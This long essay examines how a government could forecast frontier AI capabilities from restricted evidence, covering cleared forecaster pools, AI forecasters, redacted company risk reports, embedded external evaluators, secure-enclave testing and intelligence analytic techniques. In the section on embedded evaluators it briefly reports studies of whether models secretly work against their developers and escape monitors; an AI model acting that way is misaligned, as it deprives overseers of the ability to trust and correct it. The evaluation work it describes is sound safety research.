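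Some of the 21% probably comes from experience and training. The superforecasters had taken part in earlier seasons and could attend workshops at the project's expense, while 62% of the ordinary volunteers had only just joined. The questions covered near-term politics, economics and public health. Atanasov and colleagues point out that nobody has run the same comparison on rare events or long-term trends, which include much of what the minister wants to know.

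Other research supports even smaller groups. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) argues for well-chosen groups of three to six experts. In later work on 90 existing data sets, Mannes, Soll and Larrick found that averaging the five most knowledgeable judges worked well in a wide range of settings. In the Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll recommends doing this when there are perhaps 30 to 100 people to choose from and you can rank them on past performance. An agency with only twelve cleared forecasters has too small a pool for this advice to apply.

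Data from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are less encouraging. On questions with at least 100 forecasters, the median forecast of the site's 5 to 30 most reputable users was slightly less accurate, on average, than the median of all forecasters. The top five did worse than all the other users combined. A Metaculus formula that includes everyone but gives more weight to people with good records beat the other methods in most cases.

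The difference is probably due to how much work the selected forecasters did. A top Metaculus user can forecast once and not come back for six months, while a crowd of 200 usually includes somebody who has read today's news. The average superforecaster answered more than 70% of the questions and made over five forecasts on each. Twelve busy officials who read a file once and give an estimate would resemble the Metaculus top five more than the superforecasters, even if they were talented.

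Small groups have another advantage when people vote on a yes-or-no answer instead of averaging probabilities. Research by Mirta Galesic and colleagues, reported by the Santa Fe Institute, suggests that five to seven randomly chosen people are likely to outperform larger groups on such questions. Voting can magnify a shared mistake. For example, if half the questions are easy and each person gets them right 90% of the time, while the other half are misleading and each person gets them right only 40% of the time, the majority of a very large crowd will get nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, scoring about 50% overall. The majority of a group of five will be right about 65% of the time, because it sometimes gets a misleading question right by luck. A cleared panel that has to vote on whether a capability exists should therefore stay small.

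A small group also leaks less. Atanasov and colleagues quote Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, on why the company stopped one of its internal prediction markets. He said the subjects Google most wanted forecasts on were so sensitive that anyone who saw the prices would have become an insider under US securities rules.

If a small pool does use a market, it needs an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell at a price set by a formula. In the tournament's third year, a market with such a program had 14% lower error than one where people could trade only with each other. The advantage was largest on questions with few traders, and a market limited to cleared forecasters would have few traders on every question.

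### What clearance does to a pool

An agency can choose only from forecasters who apply for clearance, wait for it and get it, so it can't pick the twelve best in the country.

If vetting takes nine months and the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every 4.3 months, the models will handle tasks about four times as long by the time a forecaster is cleared. An expert who leaves an AI company to join the pool will therefore arrive with outdated knowledge. Agencies are tempted to avoid the delay by using people who already have clearances, but most of those people have spent their careers in the same few departments, read the same reports and learned the same habits, which raises ρ in the formula.

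Machine-learning specialists are especially hard to recruit into a cleared pool. Many work outside the country where they were born, and foreign ties can delay a security clearance or lead to its denial. Companies pay much more than governments, and academics may not want officials to review what they publish.

It is not clear how many specialists a pool needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 superforecasters and subject experts from its 2022 tournament, on the 38 questions that could be scored by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, which is a reason not to reserve every place for specialists. But the participants didn't have to interpret a confidential test report, and two groups can be equally accurate when both are wrong, as these were about AI and the mathematics olympiad.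 In a pool of twelve, I would want at least three or four people who could spot a badly designed hacking test.

The people best able to do that often work for the company that built the model. They may own its shares, and a frightening forecast could delay a release they have worked on for a year. Suppose six of the twelve work for the company and each states a probability ten points lower than they otherwise would, without quite meaning to. The pool's average falls by five points. If the pool already leaned low, its bias rises from 0.05 to 0.10 and its error from 0.024 to 0.032, which removes nearly all its advantage over the crowd that lacked the key fact.

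Replacing a company's own staff in the pool with a rival's staff would reveal the company's secrets to a competitor. Former employees are a reasonable compromise if they have sold their shares, although their knowledge goes out of date quickly. Otherwise, company staff can explain the evidence and answer the forecasters' questions without forecasting themselves.

### Four ways to set up the groups

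The simplest design is to use only cleared forecasters. It suits questions that officials can't publish, such as whether any model could pass the secret novice trial on the replica substation. But nobody outside the pool can notice a mistake that all its members share.

Using only the public crowd is cheaper and quicker. It is usually enough for questions where one company's secrets would rarely change the forecast by seven points, such as whether a model that can take over a simulated substation is available for public download.

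A third design is to ask both groups the same question and track the gap between their forecasts. Suppose the public crowd gives a 45% chance that an independent evaluator will publish a result in which a model takes over a simulated substation, and the cleared pool gives 65%. The 20-point gap might mean the pool has seen something important. It could also come from the pool's shared habits, or from its members trusting a document more because it is secret.

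The pool's and the crowd's forecasts will differ somewhat even if the secrets are worthless. The gap would typically be about nine points, given the spreads and correlations in the table and a correlation of 0.8 between the two groups' average errors because they follow the same public news. An agency can measure its own normal gap by asking both groups questions on which it holds no secrets. If the pool's forecast was already 63% before its members read the file, the agency should look for another reason why the groups disagree.

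The agency has to keep the gap secret too. If the public can see that the crowd says 45% and officials say 65%, it can infer that the file contains something alarming. So information can flow from the public crowd to the cleared pool but not back, and the crowd never learns from the comparison. (How to merge the two answers into one number is a separate problem.)

The fourth design starts with a public tournament and then clears the people who do best. Suppose 2,000 people enter and the agency invites the top 2%, or 40 people. If half agree to vetting and 60% of those pass, the agency gets its twelve forecasters. They would probably have more accurate judgment and more varied careers than twelve existing officials. If that reduced σ to 0.15 and ρ to 0.4, the pool's error would fall from 0.024 to 0.013.

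Choosing forecasters through a tournament and then vetting them for clearance looks like the best design for an agency that has time. Nine months of each takes a year and a half, so the agency has to start well before it knows which questions will be urgent. One season is also a noisy measure of skill. Among ordinary volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, the correlation between people's rankings in one season and the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where one big bet can decide a trader's result. A poll is therefore the better way to find talent, and cleared forecasters should have to keep earning their places.

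While it waits, the agency can run the third design with whoever already has clearance. The harm question, about a power cut caused by an AI-assisted attack, is a good candidate because the crowd can judge how often such attacks succeed and the cleared pool can check whether anyone is planning one.

### AI forecasters inside the restricted network

An agency could also install an AI forecaster on its closed network, which would avoid having to vet another thousand people. A year or so ago, this would have meant accepting worse forecasts. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested twelve models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that even the best were significantly worse than expert forecasters. From a linear trend, Lu expected models to catch up before May 2027.

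They seem to have done so about a year early. In early 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots on 99 questions. The professionals led by 1.25 points on the site's head-to-head scale, where zero means equal accuracy, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that the lead shrank to 0.26 points in the summer. Neither of the 2026 leads was statistically significant. The best people still have an edge as individuals. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

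Selection also helped among the bots. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. In the spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and larger teams did worse.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, using the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The institute had acknowledged this problem and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn. The objection to that benchmark is fair, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

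Another criticism matters more for secret work. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and the AI systems can see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the benchmark's entrants scored worse than the price they were given and that none clearly beat it. Some of their accuracy therefore comes from a human crowd, and they would not have that help with classified questions, which no public market prices.

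A closed network also cuts the AI off from the news. *AIA Forecaster* tested a model on market questions without showing it the prices. The model's Brier score was 0.085 with live search and 0.116 without it. Giving the model the market price instead of search improved the score from 0.116 to 0.103. An agency could get some of the same benefit by copying news articles and the public crowd's forecasts onto the closed network every day.

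Unlike a person, an AI forecaster can forecast independently with and without a document, because the agency can start two fresh copies and give the document to only one. If several pairs average 35% without the document and 60% with it, the document accounts for the difference, although the AI may be giving it too much or too little weight.

### Simulated experts and systems like themselves

In the Delphi method, experts give their estimates separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons, and revise. Three rounds with people typically take three to four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the whole panel with a language model, which answered as five characters, including a malware engineer and a former intelligence analyst.

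One of their tests is close to what the minister needs. On three sets of hacking tasks, they hid one AI agent's success rate and had the panel estimate it in a single round from the other agents' results. For the two leading models they tried, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates and were off by about five percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other agents' results gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

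The panel depended heavily on knowing the agents' names. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tests, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one set of tasks and turned negative on the other two. This is a serious problem for forecasting unreleased frontier models, because a model known only as "playful-panda" has no public reputation for the panel to draw on. The file would have to describe the model's training and its results on other tests in some detail. On one set of tasks, the largest errors also came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, as the next frontier model usually will be.

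The five characters were also much less varied than five people. In a simulated panel on ransomware, different characters played by the same model gave first estimates only 2.4 points apart on average, and 0.5 points apart after reading the summary. The same character played by two different models gave estimates 4.8 points apart at first and 4.4 afterwards. In the formula, characters who share a model have a ρ close to 1, so adding more of them barely helps. An agency would do better to use models from several companies.

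Even then, AI models would be forecasting the abilities of systems like themselves. A model learns about AI mostly from text written before its training ended, so its forecasts may be based on systems that are no longer the best. Different companies' models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are likely to be correlated. The company that trained the forecaster may also have built the model being assessed. That training could affect how the forecaster describes the company's products, even if nobody intended it to, and this influence is harder to detect than an employee's shares in the company.

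Nobody seems to have measured this bias, but an agency could test for it. It could choose models that came out after the AI forecaster's training ended and whose results the testers already know, then give the forecaster the old files on them with the names replaced by codenames. If the forecaster's estimates are consistently too low, or are lower relative to the known results for its own developer's models than for rivals' models, the agency will have a measure of b before it relies on the forecaster for a real decision.

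## Getting restricted evidence to the forecasters

The twelve people in the minister's cleared pool know only what the company chooses to tell them about its hacking test and what the intelligence agency chooses to tell them about the criminal group. Either could send as little as one vague sentence, and the company could go as far as giving outsiders a desk, a laptop and the model. More detail allows a better forecast but makes a leak more damaging.

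### Tear lines

Intelligence agencies often write both a full version of a secret report and a shorter one that gives the substance without the details that would expose the source, so that more people can read it. Officials call the shorter version a tear line, after the mark where a clerk could tear the page. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 209 (2012) sets the rules for writing tear lines.

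The agency that wrote the report decides what goes into the tear line. Suppose the full report describes a phone call on 3 March in which the leader of a criminal group offered $200,000 to anyone who could reprogram a particular make of pump controller, and complained that two recruits had already failed. The tear line might be "A criminal group is interested in water companies but lacks skilled staff." A forecaster who reads only this doesn't learn that the group has money, that it has tried twice, or that the evidence is the leader's own words. If another tear line arrives next month about "criminal interest in utilities", the forecaster can't tell whether it comes from a new source or the same phone call, and may count the same evidence twice.

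An agency can easily fix some of this by adding a note to the sentence, such as "one source with direct knowledge, this year, not previously reported". Forecasters can then judge how much weight to give the sentence and whether they have seen the evidence before. The note reveals little unless very few people knew the fact.

### Risk reports with parts removed

AI companies do something similar when they publish a risk report and keep a fuller version private. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that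 one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate, but a forecaster could easily have misread it, because it would also have been true if the factor were 1.3. A year's research takes about nine months at a factor of 1.3 and about six at 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

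Redactions show readers that information is missing, but vague wording can hide just as much without any visible sign. Forecasters should therefore ask what range of facts would have allowed a company to write the same sentence.

### Reports that the law requires

Some laws make companies tell officials things they don't tell the public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that a company uses only internally. It applies most strictly to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework that deals with internal use and, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so forecasters outside government can't get them.

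The law is less useful for finding out when criminals might get hold of a model. A forecaster would want to know about the theft of a model's weights on the day it happened, but the theft counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury, and companies have 15 days to report such incidents.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to report stolen weights to the AI Office within five days of discovering the theft. The EU's AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market, so it largely does not apply to models that stay inside the company. Officials may still learn of a new model before its training ends, because a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model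 will pass the law's threshold for computing power. Signatories to the Code also file estimates of when their models will reach the next tier of risk.

These reports go to an emergency agency in California, a financial regulator in New York and the AI Office in Brussels. A forecasting team that wants to see all of them has to negotiate with each office separately.

### Government tests before release

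The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test some models before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. They sometimes get more access than other outsiders. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave both bodies several versions of their safety filters, with details of how the filters work and their known weaknesses. But AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

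Under the classified process that President Trump ordered in June 2026, companies can voluntarily submit a model up to 30 days before release. A forecaster cleared for the process could compare the model's score with the secret official threshold. The main weakness is that companies choose what to submit, so if officials have no alarming result for a company, it may have no alarming model or may not have submitted one.

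Some tests require classified knowledge. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude in a classified setting in 2024. The agency couldn't explain which answers were dangerous without revealing weapons secrets, and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations. So the agency gave the company a list of warning signs it could share. Anthropic used the list to build a filter, and they tried it on invented conversations. In 2025 Anthropic reported that the filter distinguished harmful from harmless nuclear questions with 96% accuracy in early tests. This result helps a forecaster assess the safeguard, but it doesn't show how much an unfiltered Claude could help a bomb-maker, which is what the classified tests were for.

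### How deeply evaluators can look

"Access to the model" can mean anything from typing questions into it to reading its internal calculations. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access so that companies and evaluators could state more clearly what they were offering or requesting.

| Level | What evaluators can do | What the company tells them | When it might suit |
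|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Question the model and read its answers and chains of thought, including versions without safety training | Broad topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions and tools, brief statements about internal results | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | Also train the model further on their own data and see the probability it gives each possible next word | Also how the company ran its own tests | Large jumps in capability |
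| AL3 ("white-box") | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings | Full internal test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | Step changes in capability, or when the release depends on the result |

They think the EU's code requires at least AL1. The code also treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week.

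Deeper access mostly helps evaluators avoid missing a capability. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. With AL2 access, the evaluator can calculate the chance of a particular short answer from the model's probabilities, without waiting for it to appear.

This affects how much a forecaster should lower an estimate after a reassuring result. Suppose the pool gives a 55% chance that a hidden model can take over the replica substation, and evaluators then report that the model failed. If the evaluators had only a rushed week and would have detected the capability half the time, the forecast should fall to 38%. If they had enough time and access to detect it 90% of the time, the forecast should fall to 11%. (Both figures assume that a model without the capability never passes.) An evaluation summary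 that leaves out the access level is therefore hard to use.

Deeper access also carries more risk for the company. An evaluator can work out some of a model's design from its word probabilities, and one who works for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and using temporary accounts, activity logs and reading rooms. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach". As of January, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

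### Evaluators inside the companies

By late 2026, evaluators were working inside two of the companies. The main argument for this, made in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that evaluators used to see only the finished model, shortly before its release, and so could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets. Instead, it would show the evidence to evaluators and have them publish their conclusions.

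Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's and had no right to veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). They got company equipment, a workspace and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). For the first assessment, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

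METR concluded that, on tasks with clear goals, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Using Anthropic's index of capabilities, METR estimated a factor of 1.9, and 1.4 when it included every developer's models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that the company might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

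These numbers are useful to anyone extending a trend, but the public can't check the reasoning behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second group of readers would help interpret such evidence, and they could come from a cleared pool that excluded rivals' employees.

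OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four outside teams in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the teams to delay publication.

| Team at OpenAI | What it examines | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
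| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures its monitors may have missed | Only that run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior work | Six weeks from early December; can't publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

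Mowshowitz (2026) describes most of these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the choice of teams but thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI can't ask Apollo for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. If OpenAI won't confirm something an employee said, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

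OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the teams seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the field had no standards for such work yet, that assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. The critics are right that the access fell short of what Altman promised, since Transluce describes its own access as not comparable to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

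The terms are still better than they were. OpenAI's earlier contracts, excerpted in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), required testers to get written approval before publishing and made all output from unreleased models confidential. Transluce will have editorial control of its report and can list what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

The new arrangements still leave the minister with two large gaps. Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models covers the models that outsiders know least about. And OpenAI's four teams mostly study whether models misbehave, so their findings won't show a forecaster when criminals could use a model to break into a water company. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for assessors, which include time for the company to fix problems before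 anyone publishes them. This is sensible for security, but a forecaster may read about a weakness weeks after the evaluators found it.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. A government or a cleared pool of forecasters could close part of the gap by asking OpenAI for the same document.

### Tests in which neither side shows its secrets

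Suppose AISI has 200 secret hacking questions for testing a company's model. It doesn't want the company to see them, because the company could train the model on the answers, and the company doesn't want to hand over the model. They could run the test in a secure enclave, a part of a processor that keeps its contents encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read them.

AISI and the company first agree on a short program that puts the questions to the model, marks the answers and gives both sides only the total score. They load the program into the enclave, and the processor issues a signed fingerprint of it. Each side checks the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has changed the program. AISI then sends its questions and the company sends its model, both encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.

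OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this with AISI and Anthropic in 2024, using the old public model GPT-2 and public biology questions in place of real secrets. The trial showed that the procedure works on a small model, but not that it would work on a frontier model that needs many processors and uses tools for hours. Charnock and colleagues note that everyone still has to be online at the same time, and that these methods must become more efficient before people can rely on them at scale.

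Even if the test reports only a total score, the company could work out the correct answers by running it repeatedly, changing the model's answer to one question each time and checking whether the total changed. The two sides therefore need to limit the number of runs.

A secure enclave also can't show whether the company supplied its best model. To address this, companies could log a fingerprint of every model when their staff start using it. An auditor could then check that the tested model was the newest on the list, without seeing any of the models.

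### Reading silence

In nearly all of these channels, whoever chooses what to share has an interest in the forecast. An agency may stress the threats that justify its budget, and a company may prefer to share its reassuring tests. In its assessment of four companies in early 2026, METR flagged redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Forecasters need to ask what their sources would have told them if the facts had been different.

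In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why silence can be revealing. If sellers can prove the quality of their goods for free, the seller with the best goods will do so. Buyers then assume the silent sellers are worse than average, so the next best seller also speaks up, and this continues until only the worst stay silent. The argument works less well for AI companies because they have many reasons to say nothing. A strong hacking result might also attract customers or frighten regulators, so it isn't obvious which results a company would want to hide.

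Suppose the pool gives a 20% chance that a company's new model can pass a hacking test. Two months go by and the company publishes nothing. What the pool should conclude depends on the company's habits:

| The company's habit | Chance of silence if the model passes | Chance of silence if it fails | Forecast after the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes routinely but holds back alarming results | 70% | 30% | 37% |
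| Advertises strong results | 20% | 50% | 9% |
| Never publishes such results | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The same silence can nearly double the forecast, halve it or leave it unchanged. Forecasters should write down the guesses in the middle two columns before the silence begins, because afterwards it's too easy to choose the explanation that fits what they already believe.

In May, METR (2026) used silence in this way when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research. METR found the company's evidence inadequate. The evidence came partly from a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. This inference is reasonable for a released model,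 since many users would have noticed and some would have reported it publicly. The same silence would be very weak evidence about a hidden model with a few hundred users under confidentiality agreements.

Intelligence agencies often refuse to confirm or deny any claim, even a false one, because they know people draw conclusions from their silence. Companies could do the opposite for a cleared pool of forecasters by answering the same questions on the same date every quarter, so that a late or missing answer would stand out. One question could be whether the company has any result that contradicts what it has shared. OpenAI set a precedent in 2025 when it told METR that METR's findings on a model did not contradict the company's internal results, as Charnock and colleagues mention. A false answer to a direct question is also riskier for a company than an omission, because a whistleblower could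 expose it.

### How widely to share

The best argument for wider sharing is that outsiders find mistakes. The error in Anthropic's survey is one example. Another is OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the model might become if someone retrained it for harm. It showed its methods to outside assessors and changed the final procedure because of their comments (OpenAI). The assessors could comment without running the expensive experiment themselves.

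The argument against giving more people access is that every reader is a possible leak. If each person with access has a 0.5% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 6% for twelve people and 39% for a hundred. Thieves would also have more laptops and accounts to attack. A leak about training methods would help rivals, and one about weaknesses in a model's safeguards would help attackers get around them. Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities may hold the worst combination, a model without safety training and notes on how to misuse it.

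But a forecaster rarely needs the most dangerous details. To estimate when a model could break into a water company, the pool needs the success rate, the test conditions and the results for earlier models, but not the working attack. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar in December, when they announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography but withheld the methods. Someone independent still has to examine the attack, because the test's mock network may have been unrealistically easy. Two or three specialists could do that and tell the rest of the pool how far to trust the result.

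How long a secret stays dangerous matters too. Most test scores are public within a few months, so a company loses little by showing them to fifty forecasters early. But a method for breaking into a pump controller remains dangerous until water companies replace the controllers, which could take years.

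## Structured analytic techniques and what tests of them found

The minister's cleared pool now has a file, but it has gaps, and someone may have planted part of it. Intelligence services have long worked with such evidence. They make analysts express doubt in standard words and teach them structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for making assumptions, evidence and alternatives explicit. Congress required US agencies to use these techniques in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. Researchers did not test the techniques carefully until much later, and the best-known one did badly.

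### Seven phrases for probability

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, sets the rules for written analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203. In ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts have two sets of phrases to choose from:

| Probability | Phrase | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
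| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The phrases are a response to an old problem. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s, wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* that his colleagues had agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked what odds they meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. Kennedy found this encouraging, but the general who wrote it meant "not too good".

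Readers can agree fairly closely on the probability that a verbal forecast implies. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) had five people read a declassified estimate that called outside actors "not likely" to be a major driver of violence in Iraq. The readers put the implied probability that outside actors would not be a major driver between 70% and 85%. Across ten publications, the researchers found 144 forecasts that experts could check. Of the 34 events that readers thought the text implied were about 80% likely, 28 happened, as did seven of the 15 they put at about 60%. But eight of the ten publications came from private companies, and the readers of classified reports in the ICPM study disagreed with one another far more.

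Probability phrases lose information even when the reader knows their official ranges. The minister would order emergency work if the chance of an AI-assisted power cut reached 5%, and the current forecast is 1%, but "almost no chance" covers both numbers. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015) measured this kind of loss by rounding 764,448 numerical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project to various sets of phrases. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, and skilled, experienced forecasters lost the most accuracy. The forecasters had all worked in numbers, so the study only simulated the effect of using phrases. Mandel has proposed a direct trial in which some analysts would use the seven phrases and others would use numbers.

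Analysts may not use the official scale much. A practitioner writing for The Cipher Brief called it restrictive and cumbersome, and said analysts were "quite unlikely" to use it, meaning less than 30% of the time, a range that isn't on the scale. A pool forecasting AI capabilities should give each probability as a number, and add the scale's phrase if officials expect one.

### Likelihood and confidence

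ODNI also has analysts separate likelihood, the chance that something will happen, from confidence, how good the basis for the judgment is. Suppose two advisers each say there is a 60% chance that a hidden model can break into a water company. One has read a single anonymous leak, and the other has studied the model's test logs for a week. They agree on the likelihood, but the second should have higher confidence. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

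Readers and analysts still confuse likelihood with confidence. The National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024), in a paper written in 2019 and released five years later, blamed the directive's failure to define high, moderate and low confidence. Agencies invented their own criteria, and most reports seemed to default to "moderate". NIU gave the example of analysts who say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow but that they have low confidence in this judgment, which makes no sense because evidence that poor can't justify near certainty.

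A forecaster can avoid the problem by saying how much the estimate might change. The adviser with the leak could write "60%, but next month's test could take it to 20% or 90%", while the one with the logs might write "60%, and I expect little to change it". The minister then knows whether waiting a month is worthwhile.

### Checking the assumptions

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down their forecast and list everything that has to be true for it to hold, including what seems too obvious to mention. For each assumption, they ask why they believe it, what would make it false, and whether it was true last year but no longer is. They then work out what the forecast would be without that assumption. ODNI requires analysts to state in finished reports any assumption their argument depends on and to explain what follows if it is wrong.

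Suppose an adviser forecasts a 15% chance that criminals will gain access to a capable model by the end of the year. The adviser has assumed that nobody will publish a similar model for download, and gives that assumption a 90% chance of holding. The adviser puts the criminals' chance at 10% if the assumption holds and 60% if it fails, which produces the 15% (0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.60). A colleague then points out that two developers have promised downloadable models by November. If the assumption has only a 70% chance of holding, the forecast rises to 25%.

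There is little direct evidence that the check improves accuracy. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, complain that agencies adopted most structured techniques because they looked sensible, and made little effort to test them. But the check takes perhaps an hour, and even if it doesn't improve accuracy, the pool learns whether its members had been assuming different things.

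### A delayed model and three explanations

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from gathering support for a favorite theory. It has eight steps:

1. List all the possible explanations, or hypotheses.
2. List the important evidence.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, and rate how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
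4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the least against it is the most likely.
6. Check whether the answer depends on a few items that might be wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the winner.
8. List future events that would change the conclusion.

Suppose a company told customers to expect a new model in September. By December, the model has not appeared and the company has said nothing. The pool considers three main reasons for the delay: the model is dangerous, the model is faulty, or the company is waiting for a better commercial moment. The table gives the pool's ratings, which are invented for this example. The percentages in brackets, which are not part of ACH, are the chance of seeing each item of evidence if the hypothesis is true.

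| Evidence | Dangerous | Faulty | Commercial delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has not explained the delay | +1 (80%) | +1 (80%) | +1 (80%) |
| It is still hiring sales staff | +1 (90%) | +1 (90%) | +1 (90%) |
| Its own staff use the model every day, according to a leak | +1 (60%) | −2 (10%) | +1 (60%) |
| It has hired outside hacking specialists on short contracts | +2 (60%) | −1 (20%) | −1 (20%) |
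| A rival cut its prices in the week of the planned launch | 0 (20%) | 0 (20%) | +2 (40%) |
| **ACH score (negative ratings only)** | **0** | **−3** | **−1** |

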